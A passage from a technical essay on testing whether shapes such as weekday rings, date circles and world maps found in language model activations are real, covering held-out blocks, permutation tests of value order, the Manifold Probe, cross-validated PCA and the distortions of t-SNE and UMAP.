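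New prompts would not correct a poor list of candidate shapes either. The knot's coordinates are sums of waves that repeat every 24, 12 and 8 hours, and the 12-hour waves account for 73% of their variance. The knot therefore tends to place 3 a.m. near 3 p.m., which could help it fit a model that represents "three" similarly in both. One of the two spirals on the list also makes two turns a day. The list did not include a plain circle with a 12-hour period, so the knot's wins may be due mostly to a 12-hour cycle rather than to its knotted shape.

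### Lucky splits

On the third set of prompts in the same experiment, the winning spiral scored 0.67 on one fold and 0.45 on another. A researcher who had split those 240 sentences only once could have reported either figure, and readers could not have told whether the split was a lucky one. Cross-validation is designed to reduce this dependence on a single split by averaging over several, which here gave 0.60 over five folds. Repeating it with new splits also helps. When the error bar around an average of many splits is narrow, the score does not depend on one lucky split, and randomly dividing the same activations again would give nearly the same result.

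## Which data to hold out

Held-out data can only reveal failures on the kinds of input that the split keeps out of training. When researchers split prompts at random, every value, such as each weekday, season or month, still appears in the training data. A good held-out score then shows that the projection works on new sentences about those values, but not that the values lie on the proposed shape. To test the shape, researchers need to hold out whole values or whole stretches of a scale or map, or compare the true order of the values with other orders.

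Testing on new sentences can still be a narrow test. Tiblias and colleagues filled templates with random names, actions and times, so a held-out prompt about a familiar duration differs from the training prompts mainly in who did what. Their list of durations includes equivalent phrases, such as "1 year" and "12 months", or "2 weeks" and "14 days". Training on one phrase in a pair and testing on the other would be a stricter test of wording. A split by value would have to hold out both phrases.

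The type of text matters too. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read numbers from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on synthetic arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the arithmetic prompts did not generalize to ordinary text. A random split of the arithmetic prompts would not have revealed this failure.

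### Seven clusters on a heptagon

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as unrelated features, with no calendar order. Prompts about the same day give almost the same activation. Each day's average activation is called its centroid, and the centroids all have the same length and are at right angles to one another.

The centroids of the seven days of the week give only six independent equations per axis, and the projection has thousands of weights. A linear map can therefore place the days at the corners of a heptagon in calendar order, alphabetical order or any other order. Held-out prompts about Monday land on Monday's corner because their activations resemble the Monday activations from training. The held-out fit is nearly perfect and, by symmetry, equally good for every order.

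More prompts don't help, because there are still only seven centroids. Reducing the activations with PCA helps less than it seems to. The circular probe of Engels and colleagues uses five principal components, and after shuffling the labels on its 49 prompts individually, it would explain about 10% of the variance by chance. After shuffling the labels by day instead, so that the seven prompts about each day still share a label, it could explain up to 5/6 (83%) by chance on average. It would reach that figure if the five components captured only differences between days.

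The result changes when the researcher leaves out a whole day. For example, the researcher can use a heptagon of radius 1 centred on zero and fit the projection to Monday through Saturday.

1. The seven corners sum to zero, so the six training targets average −1/6 of Sunday's position.
2. The fit subtracts the training averages from the activations and the targets, then finds weights that send each centred activation to its centred target.
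3. Many sets of weights do this exactly. The minimum-norm fit has the smallest weights, and ridge regression approaches it as the penalty shrinks. It uses only directions in which the six training days differ from one another.
4. Sunday's centroid is at right angles to all those directions, so the projection places Sunday at the average of the training targets, which is −1/6 of its true position.

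Sunday lands close to the centre and slightly on the wrong side. It is 1.11 from its neighbours, Saturday and Monday, when the correct distance is 0.87, and 0.85 from Wednesday and Thursday, when the correct distance is 1.95.

If the centroids formed a regular heptagon in a plane, the six training days would determine the map of that plane, and Sunday would land exactly on its corner. Real activations may fall between these extremes. For example, if each centroid is the sum of a position on a ring and an equally long component unique to that day, Sunday lands in the right direction but at 65% of the right distance. Researchers should therefore check the direction of a held-out value as well as its distance from the target.

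Stress is undefined when the held-out data contain only one day, because every ideal distance is zero. Holding out two of the seven days at a time avoids this and gives 21 possible splits. With unrelated features, both held-out days land in almost the same place, so the stress is close to 1 and the fit score is close to 0.

The researcher also has to centre the data using the average of the training days alone. Suppose they instead subtract the average of all seven days before splitting the data, and then fit weights without a constant term. Sunday's centred activation is now minus the sum of the other six, and its target is minus the sum of theirs. Sunday therefore lands exactly on its corner whatever order the days are placed in, although the model has no order.

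Štefánik and colleagues ran a test of this kind on six models, leaving out one weekday or month at a time. Their probe assigns a sine wave to each learned feature and scores a candidate day by the heights of the waves at that day's number, so it can identify a day missing from its training data. It identified 6 of 7 weekdays and 11 of 12 months in every model, while guessing would get about one of each right. An earlier design identified 3 to 7 weekdays and 5 to 10 months.

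The misses were always Monday and January, the first items on each list. When Štefánik and colleagues reversed the lists, the probe missed Sunday and December instead, so they suspect a flaw in how the probe handles the value zero. They report the best held-out accuracies, so some of the success may come from choosing settings that suited the held-out words. The results are still much better evidence of a regular order than a prompt-level split could provide.

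### Four seasons in any shape

The season task of Tiblias and colleagues closely resembles the example of unrelated features, but with four clusters instead of seven. The table gives the fit scores from their resampled runs on the instruction-tuned models, which have standard errors between 0.005 and 0.011. It omits the discrete circle, whose impossible distances limit its score.

| Shape | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | gemma-2-2b |
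|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 6.42 | 6.85 | 7.96 | 6.85 |
| Semicircle | 6.29 | 6.55 | 7.67 | 6.60 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 6.22 | 6.43 | 7.53 | 6.47 |
| Circle | 5.98 | 6.52 | 7.79 | 6.49 |
| Line | 6.13 | 6.31 | 7.34 | 6.41 |
| Logarithmic line | 6.06 | 6.23 | 7.36 | 6.25 |

All six shapes fit with typical distance errors between 2% and 5%, because a linear map can move four tight clusters into any of these arrangements. The scores therefore mostly measure how tightly the prompts about each season cluster.

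The error bars are narrow because each resample contains dozens of prompts about every season, so the four centroids hardly move between resamples. The uncertainty about the shape comes from having only four seasons, which resampling doesn't change.

Clusters may rank first in all four models because the cluster target spreads its errors over three axes, while a circle has only two. If prompts scatter equally in all directions around each centroid, the cluster target would beat an evenly spaced circle even when opposite seasons were 12% farther apart than neighbouring ones.

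Prompt-level splits can still be informative when a good fit is not automatic. If durations formed unrelated clusters, every line used as a target would score about the same, however its points were spaced. In Llama-3.2-3B, the logarithmic line scored 2.94 on durations and the evenly spaced line scored 1.87, a larger gap than unrelated clusters would produce.

### Permuting the order of the values

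To test the order of the values, a researcher can keep all the prompts about each day together and reassign the days to positions on the shape. The researcher then refits the projection for each order and compares the true order's score with the rest. Shuffling labels across prompts cannot test the order.

The number of values limits how strong this evidence can be, because the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of distinct orders. Rotating or reversing a circle leaves all its distances unchanged, so n values evenly spaced on a circle have (n − 1)!/2 distinct orders. On an evenly spaced line, only reversal leaves the distances unchanged, so there are n!/2 distinct orders.

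| Values | Circular orders | Smallest p-value | Orders on a line | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seasons | 3 | 0.33 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 7 days | 360 | 0.0028 | 2,520 | 0.0004 |
| 12 months | 19,958,400 | 0.00000005 | 239,500,800 | 0.000000004 |

An order test on four seasons can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however many prompts are used. To reach it, a circle needs at least six values, which have 60 possible orders and a smallest p-value of 0.017. For twelve months, a researcher would test a random sample of orders instead of all 20 million. With 999 random orders plus the true one, the smallest p-value is 0.001.

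The researcher should report how far the true order leads the others, as well as its rank. With a prompt-level split, a slight tendency for neighbouring days to be closer together could put the true order first among 360 by a tiny margin. Scoring each order on held-out days should widen the margin if the ring is real. A significant result is evidence only about the order, since days on an arch or an uneven loop could pass the test too.

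### The shortest tour through the weekdays

Gupta and colleagues checked the order of the weekdays without a target shape or a fitted projection. They averaged the activations for each day over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the distances between the seven averages in the full activation space. They then found the shortest closed tour through all seven. For every weekday curve they fitted, this tour visited the days in calendar order.

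The labels only determine which activations to average, so they cannot put the days in order. If all orders were equally likely, the calendar order would come up one time in 360. In the steering experiments, the calendar order held at every layer from 2 to 28, although these 27 results are not independent.

Days on an arch would also pass this check, because the shortest tour follows the arch and returns straight across its base. An arch differs from a ring in having a larger gap between Sunday and Monday. Gupta and colleagues used PCA to find a plane in which neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart, compared with 51° on a regular heptagon, so the ring closes without an unusually large gap.

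### Neighbouring dates

Continuous labels have a similar problem, because a neighbouring value in the training data can be almost as useful as an identical one. Tiblias and colleagues drew dates from all 365 days of the year. If the dates in a training set of 450 prompts fall evenly over the year, about 71% of held-out prompts share their date with a training prompt, and about 98% have a training prompt within one day.

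A random split can therefore make a coarse representation look like a ring. Suppose a model had twelve unrelated features, one for each month, and no information about the order of the months or the day of the month. A projection could still learn each month's place on the circle from the training labels and put every date at the centre of its month. The held-out fit score would be about 4.5, or about 2.3 with four unrelated features for the quarters of the year.

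The cross-validated scores for the date circle in the three main models were between 2.50 and 3.27. Twelve unordered month features, read with some noise, could produce all of these scores. Engels and colleagues found rings for months with PCA, which suggests that the order is real, but the fit scores do not establish it. Holding out whole months would be a better test, because a projection that relies on separate month features cannot place a month that was left out of the fit.

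### Leaving out countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this kind of test to check whether their world map came from features for countries, with the probe learning where each country is. They held out one whole country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year, trained probes on the rest, and tested them on the held-out block.

They measured the result with what they call proximity error. For each place, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70b. The last column shows how much of the improvement over chance remained after they removed the block from training.

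| Dataset | Missing block | Error with ordinary split | Error with block missing | Improvement retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 78% |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 82% |
| New York places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 28% |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 99% |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 96% |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 94% |

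The results for time are strong because the error hardly rose when a century was held out. A set of unrelated features for centuries could not have placed people from the missing century. However, most missing centuries have neighbours on both sides, which makes them easier to place than a missing country, and the averages do not show whether the error was higher for the first and last centuries.

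The results for places are more mixed. Country features alone cannot explain them, because the probes did much better than chance on held-out countries. But the error more than doubled, and in New York most of the improvement over chance disappeared. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probes tended to place held-out countries in the right direction relative to other places but not at the right coordinates. They call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They also acknowledge that yes-or-no features spanning several countries could explain the results. A feature for Western Europe, for instance, would help a probe place French towns even if its training data included no places in France.

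They also held out types of entity. A latitude probe could combine one direction for cities with an unrelated one for lakes, and a random split would not distinguish this from a single latitude direction. When they held out a whole type of place, the error on world places rose from 0.113 to 0.147 in Llama-2-70b, so the probe mostly generalized. When they held out a type of creative work, such as books, the error rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271. The predicted order was still good, so the probe seems to have shifted the dates of the held-out type as a group.

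Even their ordinary splits kept all works by one creator on the same side, and did the same for buildings in one complex, such as a university or an airport. Otherwise the probe could have predicted a song's date from its artist.

### Blocks and buffers

Researchers who map species, pollution or disease have the same problem, because nearby places tend to have similar measurements. In one comparison cited in *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023), random cross-validation gave estimates up to 40% more optimistic than spatial cross-validation. The usual remedy is blocked cross-validation, which divides the map into areas and assigns all observations in an area to the same fold.

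The blocks need to be large enough that most test points are not close to training points. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026), a study of norovirus, divided 152 sites into ten contiguous groups, using a block size that roughly matched the distance over which virus levels were correlated. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) uses the same principle for space and adds blocks of time.

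*Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) notes that points at the edge of a block are still close to the training data. A buffer solves this by discarding the data in a strip between the training and test areas. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) illustrates buffers for grids and scattered points.

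To apply this to the date circle, a researcher could hold out March, discard the last week of February and the first week of April, and check whether the March dates fall in order between February and April. The block's boundaries matter as well as its length. A block from 16 March to 15 April is about as long, but it leaves half of each month in training, so a projection could still place the held-out dates using separate features for March and April.

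Gurnee and Tegmark chose their ridge penalty by leaving out one training sample at a time, which favours penalties that work well in familiar regions. The same review cites a 2019 study that found tuning was less sensitive to spatial structure, so how the penalty is chosen probably matters less than the choice of test data.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means predicting values that lie between training values, and extrapolation means predicting values beyond them. Interpolation is a fair test of whether a model arranges values along a particular curve, provided that the gap is too wide for the projection to succeed by copying the nearest training value. On a circle, every gap has training values on both sides. On a line, leaving out durations of about a year is a fair test if "8 months" and "2 years" stay in training, but leaving out everything above six months requires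 extrapolation, which is much harder. The projection could fail that test even if the model spaces durations logarithmically up to a year, because the model might compress longer ones further.

Štefánik and colleagues tested interpolation on the numbers from 0 to 999 by putting different numbers in the training, validation and test sets. Their sinusoidal probes identified the unseen numbers with more than 90% accuracy in most cases. This result is evidence of a regular code, but the test is weaker than leaving out a whole range such as 400 to 499, because single missing numbers usually have close neighbours in the training set.

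Weekdays have no ordinary values between them, so Engels and colleagues tried to create some with phrases such as "very early on Monday". They projected the activations for these phrases onto a plane they had found from the names of the days alone. The points shifted towards Sunday, as expected if the days lie on a continuous ring, but Gupta and colleagues dispute that the shift represents time.

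Holding out a large region can also make a probe fail when the model does have a map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models represent places with a mesh of reference points at several scales, so that a town's position is a combination of nearby points. If so, holding out a whole country would remove the examples a probe needs to learn where that country's reference points belong, and the probe would misplace the country's towns even if the model represented their positions accurately. Failure on a held-out country is therefore stronger evidence against a single flat map with the same coordinates everywhere than against spatial knowledge in general.

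The right split also depends on what the projection is for. A monitor that detects which weekday a model is processing only has to handle the same seven days, so new prompts about those days are the appropriate test. Spatial statisticians disagree about a similar question. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling* describes a critique in which ordinary cross-validation overestimated the accuracy of maps when the samples were clustered, while the spatial methods tested severely underestimated it.

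Researchers can hold out a day, a week, a month and then a quarter of the year, and plot the error against the width of the gap, rather than rely on a single gap. If a linear projection of the activations really gives a circle, the error should rise slowly. A sharp rise once whole months are missing would suggest that the projection depends on separate month features.

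## Fitting curves and maps when the shape is not fixed in advance

SMDS can only rank shapes that a researcher has already thought of. Other methods learn the shape from the activations, so they can find an uneven loop or a bent curve that no one had proposed, but they can also fit noise more easily. When the method is supervised, testing on held-out samples still reveals this overfitting. PCA needs a different kind of hold-out, and t-SNE and UMAP, two popular nonlinear methods, have no natural held-out score.

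### The Manifold Probe

Modell found a curve for time using the Manifold Probe, a supervised method that assumes an activation is the sum of two parts, x = φ(z) + η(ξ). As the concept value z varies, φ(z) traces out the manifold. The term η(ξ) depends on everything else about the input, written ξ, which the method assumes is independent of z.

A linear probe has a fixed target, such as the release year of a song. The Manifold Probe learns the target too. It looks for a function f of the year, called a feature, that some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts well. The fit minimises

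Σ (f(zᵢ) − wᵀxᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f).

The first term is the prediction error, the second is a ridge penalty on the weights, and the third penalises functions that bend sharply. Setting f and w to zero would make all three terms zero, so the method requires f to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training samples. Each later feature must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

The probe then regresses the activations on each feature fᵢ to find the direction uᵢ that encodes it, which gives the learned curve φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z). A straight line needs one feature and a circle needs two, such as a sine and a cosine. Modell proves that features of this kind recover the true curve with unlimited data.

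### Splines and the curvature penalty

Each feature is a weighted sum of cubic B-splines, which are overlapping bumps made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. For release years, Modell used 280 knots to cover 1950 to 2020, or about one every three months. For maps, he multiplied splines with 40 knots in one coordinate by splines with 80 knots in the other, which gives about 3,200 bumps.

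Functions this flexible could follow almost any chance pattern in the data, so the penalty J(f) = ∫ f″(z)² dz, the total squared curvature, has to restrain them. A straight line has a penalty of zero. For a wave of fixed height, the penalty grows with the fourth power of the frequency, so halving the wavelength makes it 16 times larger.

Researchers can choose the strengths λ_w and λ_f by k-fold cross-validation, but Modell prefers a faster method. It holds f fixed and fits w, then holds w fixed and fits f, and repeats until both settle. Each step is an ordinary penalised regression, for which statisticians have formulas that choose the penalty without refitting the model. One is generalised cross-validation (GCV), which minimises

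GCV = n‖y − ŷ‖² / (n − p)²,

where y is the target, ŷ is the fit, and p is the effective number of parameters, which falls as the penalty rises. With 400 samples, a fit with a mean squared error of 0.50 and 20 effective parameters scores 0.55. A closer fit, with an error of 0.45 and 80 effective parameters, scores 0.70, so GCV chooses the first.

The alternative, restricted maximum likelihood (REML), treats the weights as random draws from a bell curve whose width depends on the penalty. It picks the penalty that gives the observed targets the highest probability, averaged over weights drawn from that curve. Modell used REML in his experiments.

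Both formulas treat the target as fixed data. Here, the previous step fitted each target to the same samples, so the formulas may give penalties that are too weak, and held-out data are still needed.

### More samples than dimensions

The Manifold Probe can also produce a smooth, convincing curve by overfitting. When dimensions outnumber samples and the ridge penalty is negligible, every possible f fits the training data perfectly, so the prediction error no longer affects the choice of f. The probe then returns the functions with the least curvature (a straight line, then an arch, then an S-shape), and it would return the same functions for noise.

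Modell warns that the method needs many more samples than dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models. The 500 activations in a typical SMDS search would be far too few. For smaller datasets, he suggests first reducing the dimension of the activations with PCA.

He used Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets of 29,503 songs, films and books, and of 17,381 places in the United States. He recorded 4,096-dimensional activations from Llama-2-7b and trained on half of each dataset, which gave 3.6 training samples per dimension for the works and 2.1 for the places. By the counting argument, an unpenalised linear fit to shuffled values would explain about 28% of the variance in the training half for the works and 47% for the places.

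He therefore judged each feature by its R² on the test half. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Predictions that carry no information and have variance s² score about −s². The noise level of R² is therefore zero or below for every shape, so R² is easier to interpret than stress. Modell kept adding features until the test R² stayed below zero. This rule uses the test half to choose the number of features, but the effect should be small with thousands of test samples.

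For release dates, the most predictable feature at every layer was almost the year itself. For places, the best feature had a higher test R² than latitude or longitude, and three features stood out from the rest. Modell also rotated the leading features at layer 16 so that each was close to zero over most of its range. The five rotated time features separated the decades, with test R² between 0.34 and 0.44. Many of the 32 rotated space features picked out individual states.

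These results show that the activations carry much more than a single number for the year, but a smooth curve can also connect unrelated clusters. If a model had a separate feature for each decade, many functions of the year would be about equally predictable and the curvature penalty would favour the smoothest, so the probe would still put something close to the year first and draw a continuous curve through the decades. Modell's random split cannot rule this out. Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out decades and Modell's steering experiments are better evidence.

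### Why held-out rows fail for PCA

PCA learns a shape without labels, and its flexibility depends on the number of components, k. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) explains why we can't choose k by finding the components on some of the samples and measuring how well they reconstruct the others. The reconstruction error falls as k rises, whatever the data.

PCA's error on held-out activations keeps falling as components are added, even after the real structure ends, because the reconstruction uses the held-out activation itself. PCA reconstructs an activation x as VVᵀx, where the columns of V are the components. Each new component removes another part of x from the error, even if it points in a random direction. For pure noise in 3,072 dimensions, each component removes on average 1/3,072 of the original error, so the error curve slopes down steadily.

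### Holding out entries and blocks

The remedy is to make PCA predict numbers it has not seen. In 1978, Svante Wold proposed deleting scattered entries from the data matrix. A common version works as follows:

1. Delete some entries at random and fill the gaps with column averages.
2. Fit k components to the completed matrix.
3. Replace the filled-in values with the values from the fit, and repeat step 2 until they stop changing.
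4. Compare the final values with the deleted entries.

Too many components now fit the noise in the remaining entries and predict the deleted ones badly, so the error eventually rises.

Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, hold out a block instead, extending a method by Gabriel. For activations, this would mean hiding some coordinates for some of the prompts. Let A be the hidden block, B the visible part of its rows, C the visible part of its columns, and D the rest of the matrix. The prediction is

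Â = B D̂⁺ C,

where D̂ is the best approximation of D with k components and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which plays the role of division. For a matrix with rows (?, 2) and (3, 1) and one component, the prediction is 2 × 3 / 1 = 6, which makes the two rows proportional. Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact if D and the whole matrix both have rank k.

In simulations with 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, hiding a block of half the rows and half the columns gave the lowest error in all 60 cases, out of six methods compared. Using smaller blocks of 200 by 200 tended to overfit. In one setting, the matrix contained 50 real components that were too weak to estimate usefully. Keeping none of them gave the lowest error, but using the small blocks led to keeping about 43. Owen and Perry recommend dividing both rows and columns into two or three parts.

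The two approaches can disagree. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* tested them on matrices with six strong components and noise whose size varied across rows and columns. Holding out scattered entries led to the best number of components in 97 of 100 trials, while holding out blocks did so in 32. On recordings of 49 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, holding out scattered entries gave 13 components, but with blocks the error was still falling at the largest number tested.

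Even a correct count would not identify a feature manifold, because these methods detect any pattern that lets some coordinates predict others, including patterns caused by the names or wording in a prompt. Separating the concept from everything else requires extra information.

### Repeated stimuli

Neuroscientists get that information by showing an animal the same stimulus more than once. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, used recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mice that saw about 2,800 natural images, each at least twice. Their method, cross-validated PCA (cvPCA), has three steps:

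1. Find the principal components from the responses to the first showing of each image.
2. Project the responses to both showings onto each component.
3. Compute the covariance between the two sets of projections across images.

Activity unrelated to the image differs between showings and tends to average out, so the covariance estimates how much variance the image causes. The expected covariance is zero for a component fitted to pure noise. Stringer and colleagues found that the variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the responses spread over a great many dimensions.

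Pospisil and Pillow (2024) showed in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that these estimates are biased because noise affects which components PCA finds. Suppose the image causes a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and noise adds 9 to the second. The totals are 4 and 10, so PCA ranks the second direction first, and cvPCA reports variances of 1 and 4 instead of 4 and 1. Noise can also tilt the components, so that each one mixes several signal directions.

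Pospisil and Pillow estimate the average of the signal variances, the average of their squares, and so on, without using the components. They then find a curve of variances that matches these averages. In simulations based on the mouse recordings, the variances estimated by cvPCA fell too slowly from one component to the next, while the new method was accurate. On the real data, the variances fell slowly over about the first ten components and faster after that. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* gives the exponents for these two ranges as about 0.5 and 1.2, compared with 1 in the original analysis.

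This criticism concerns how the signal is divided among components. A covariance clearly above zero is still good evidence that a component carries some signal.

### What could count as a repeat in a language model

A language model gives the same activation every time it processes the same prompt, apart from rounding errors, so repeating prompts would make every component look like pure signal. A better kind of repeat, based on Modell's equation, is a pair of sentences with the same concept value but independently chosen names, actions and wording. Both activations contain φ(z), and their other parts are unrelated, so their covariance along any direction chosen in advance equals the variance caused by the concept.

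For dates, a researcher could pair two sentences about 10 March, one about Alice and one about Bob. Anything that always accompanies the date, such as the word "March", would still count as signal. Pairing "10 March" with "3/10", or with a French sentence about the same date, would remove more of these accompanying features. The choice of pairs therefore determines what counts as the concept.

Another option is to add random noise inside the network, as *Optimal Input Representation in Neural Systems at the Edge of Chaos* did in an artificial network to imitate the variability of real neurons. This method shows which components survive that kind of noise, but not which ones represent a date regardless of the sentence.

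The number of concept values also limits how many dimensions cvPCA can find. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that the mouse responses occupied about 30 dimensions for 32 images and about 1,000 dimensions for 2,800 images. Seven weekdays can give at most six dimensions. All six could have high covariance across repeats even if the days were unrelated clusters, so cvPCA can confirm that the days differ reliably but not that they form a ring.

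### t-SNE and UMAP

The nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP choose the position of every point directly. A flat picture of 500 activations has 1,000 adjustable coordinates and no weights that a researcher could apply to a new activation. Both methods try to keep neighbours together. In t-SNE, this works as follows:

1. For each point i, give every other point j a similarity proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²), scaled so that the similarities sum to 1. The width σᵢ is set so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity.
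2. Average the similarity of i to j with that of j to i, and rescale, to get pᵢⱼ.
3. Define the similarity qᵢⱼ of two points in the picture as proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²).
4. Move the points to reduce the mismatch, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

A researcher can test the picture on a new activation in two ways. They can rerun the method with the activation included, but then it is no longer held out. Or they can place it in the picture near its closest neighbours from the original space, but this requires a separate rule, and the score then depends on that rule.

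UMAP can place new points in an existing picture, but the result can be misleading. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, took a UMAP picture of cells arranged by gene activity and added random points drawn uniformly from the original space. The random points formed a false structure resembling that of the cells.

The mismatch that t-SNE minimises cannot replace a held-out score either. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. In these datasets, a lower mismatch could go with a worse picture.

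### An elephant made of cells

Chari and Pachter also built Picasso, a method that trains a neural network to arrange data in any flat shape while preserving the original distances as well as it can. They used it to draw three datasets of cells as an elephant, then compared the result with t-SNE and UMAP on how well each preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP at preserving the distances between types, and better at preserving the spread within them.

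In a reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these scores but argued that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They found that a cell's neighbours in the picture were of the same type more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% of the time for the elephant. More than 15% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the original space were also among its ten nearest in the t-SNE and UMAP pictures, compared with less than 5% for the elephant.

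The reply makes a good case that t-SNE and UMAP plots are not arbitrary, but even these plots lost most of the points' exact neighbours. A researcher who reports only one measure of fit can make an elephant-shaped plot look as good as a standard method, or much worse, depending on which measure they choose.

### Exaggerated clusters

Lause and colleagues also found that clusters were much better separated in t-SNE and UMAP pictures than in the original space. They take this as a sign that the original distances are noisy. Alternatively, the pictures may exaggerate the separation. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE can do so without limit.

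The proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves a t-SNE picture unchanged. In step 1 above, the constant multiplies all of a point's similarities by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), and scaling them to sum to 1 cancels this factor. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 10 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 9,900 to both makes the distances about 99.5 and 100. The clusters in the data have almost disappeared, but t-SNE draws exactly the same picture.

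High-dimensional noise has nearly this effect, because it adds about the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE can therefore recover clusters obscured by the noise, but for the same reason, a wide gap in its plot doesn't show how well the clusters are separated in the activations.

Bergam and colleagues proved that when all points are almost equally far apart, tiny changes to the distances can produce any picture t-SNE can draw. They changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% and got very different pictures. In pure noise with 3,072 dimensions, distances typically vary by about 1.3%, so noise falls in this unstable range. The theorem is about carefully chosen changes, so it does not imply that random noise usually forms clear clusters.

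t-SNE can also hide clusters that are present in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. This point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and t-SNE no longer showed the two clusters, although PCA did. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several changed its picture. With 2,225 news articles represented by a language model's activations, adding 220 such points could halve the separation between topics in the t-SNE picture.

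### Checks for a nonlinear picture

One check is to rerun the method on random subsets of the activations, with different starting positions and numbers of neighbours. Chari and Pachter found that common choices for the number of neighbours moved cell types around and merged distinct ones. A cluster that disappears across reruns is unreliable, but one that stays may still be exaggerated, because t-SNE distorts the data in the same way every time.

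Another check is to run the method on data without the structure in question. A researcher can shuffle each coordinate separately across samples, which keeps each coordinate's values but breaks the links between coordinates. A stricter version keeps the correlations between coordinates but removes clusters and rings. To make each artificial activation, the researcher multiplies each of the n centred activations by its own random draw from a standard normal distribution, adds the results and divides by √n. If the method shows equally clear clusters in the artificial data, its picture of the original data is not evidence of clusters.

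With labelled data, it is better to test whether the groups differ before drawing a map. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic*, compute a ratio of between-group to within-group distances in the original space, and shuffle the labels 999 times to see how large that ratio gets by chance. They then adjust the map so that the groups look about as distinct as they were in the test.

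Researchers can also compare neighbours in the picture with neighbours in the original space. Trustworthiness is a common measure of this:

T = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] Σ (rᵢⱼ − k).

N is the number of points, and the sum covers every pair in which j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in the picture but not in the original space, where j is the rᵢⱼ-th nearest. A companion measure, continuity, penalises pairs that are neighbours in the original space but not in the picture. Trustworthiness also has a noise level. With 100 points and ten neighbours, a random picture scores about 0.52. A high score shows only that the picture matches the original distances, which may be mostly noise.

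Finally, researchers can test a method on simulated data with a known answer. Bhalla and colleagues did this for a method that finds manifolds without labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and then grouped directions that tended to appear together or to exclude one another. On artificial activations built from known shapes, the groups matched the true manifolds. In a real language model, the method found familiar manifolds and some new ones, but they caution that it is unreliable when directions respond to several unrelated things.

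## Shapes caused by smoothness, data statistics or architecture

Some shapes appear in every new sample and pass every held-out test, but are weak evidence that the model has a special code for the concept. An arch appears whenever neighbouring values have similar activations. A ring can come from how often words occur together in text, and even an untrained network should give each weekday its own cluster. Cross-validation can't rule out these explanations, because the pattern is present in the activations. Researchers need to compare the activations with controls that have the same smoothness, word statistics or architecture.

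### How a straight row becomes a horseshoe

Suppose the average activations for the 1950s, 1960s, 1970s and 1980s all have length 1, and the similarity between two of them (their dot product) halves with each decade that separates them. The similarity matrix has rows (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125), (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1). PCA centres the activations, which is equivalent to double-centring this matrix, and then finds its eigenvectors:

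| Component | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Third | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.38 |

The coordinates are the unit-length eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. In the first two components, the decades lie at (0.63, 0.38), (0.32, −0.38), (−0.32, −0.38) and (−0.63, 0.38), in order along an upside-down arch.

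The row bends because similarity levels off as decades get further apart. Neighbouring decades are 1 unit apart, so a straight row would put the 1950s and 1980s 3 units apart, but they are only 1.32 units apart. Time is the only variable here, but the second axis separates the middle decades from the outer ones, which readers could easily mistake for the effect of a second variable.

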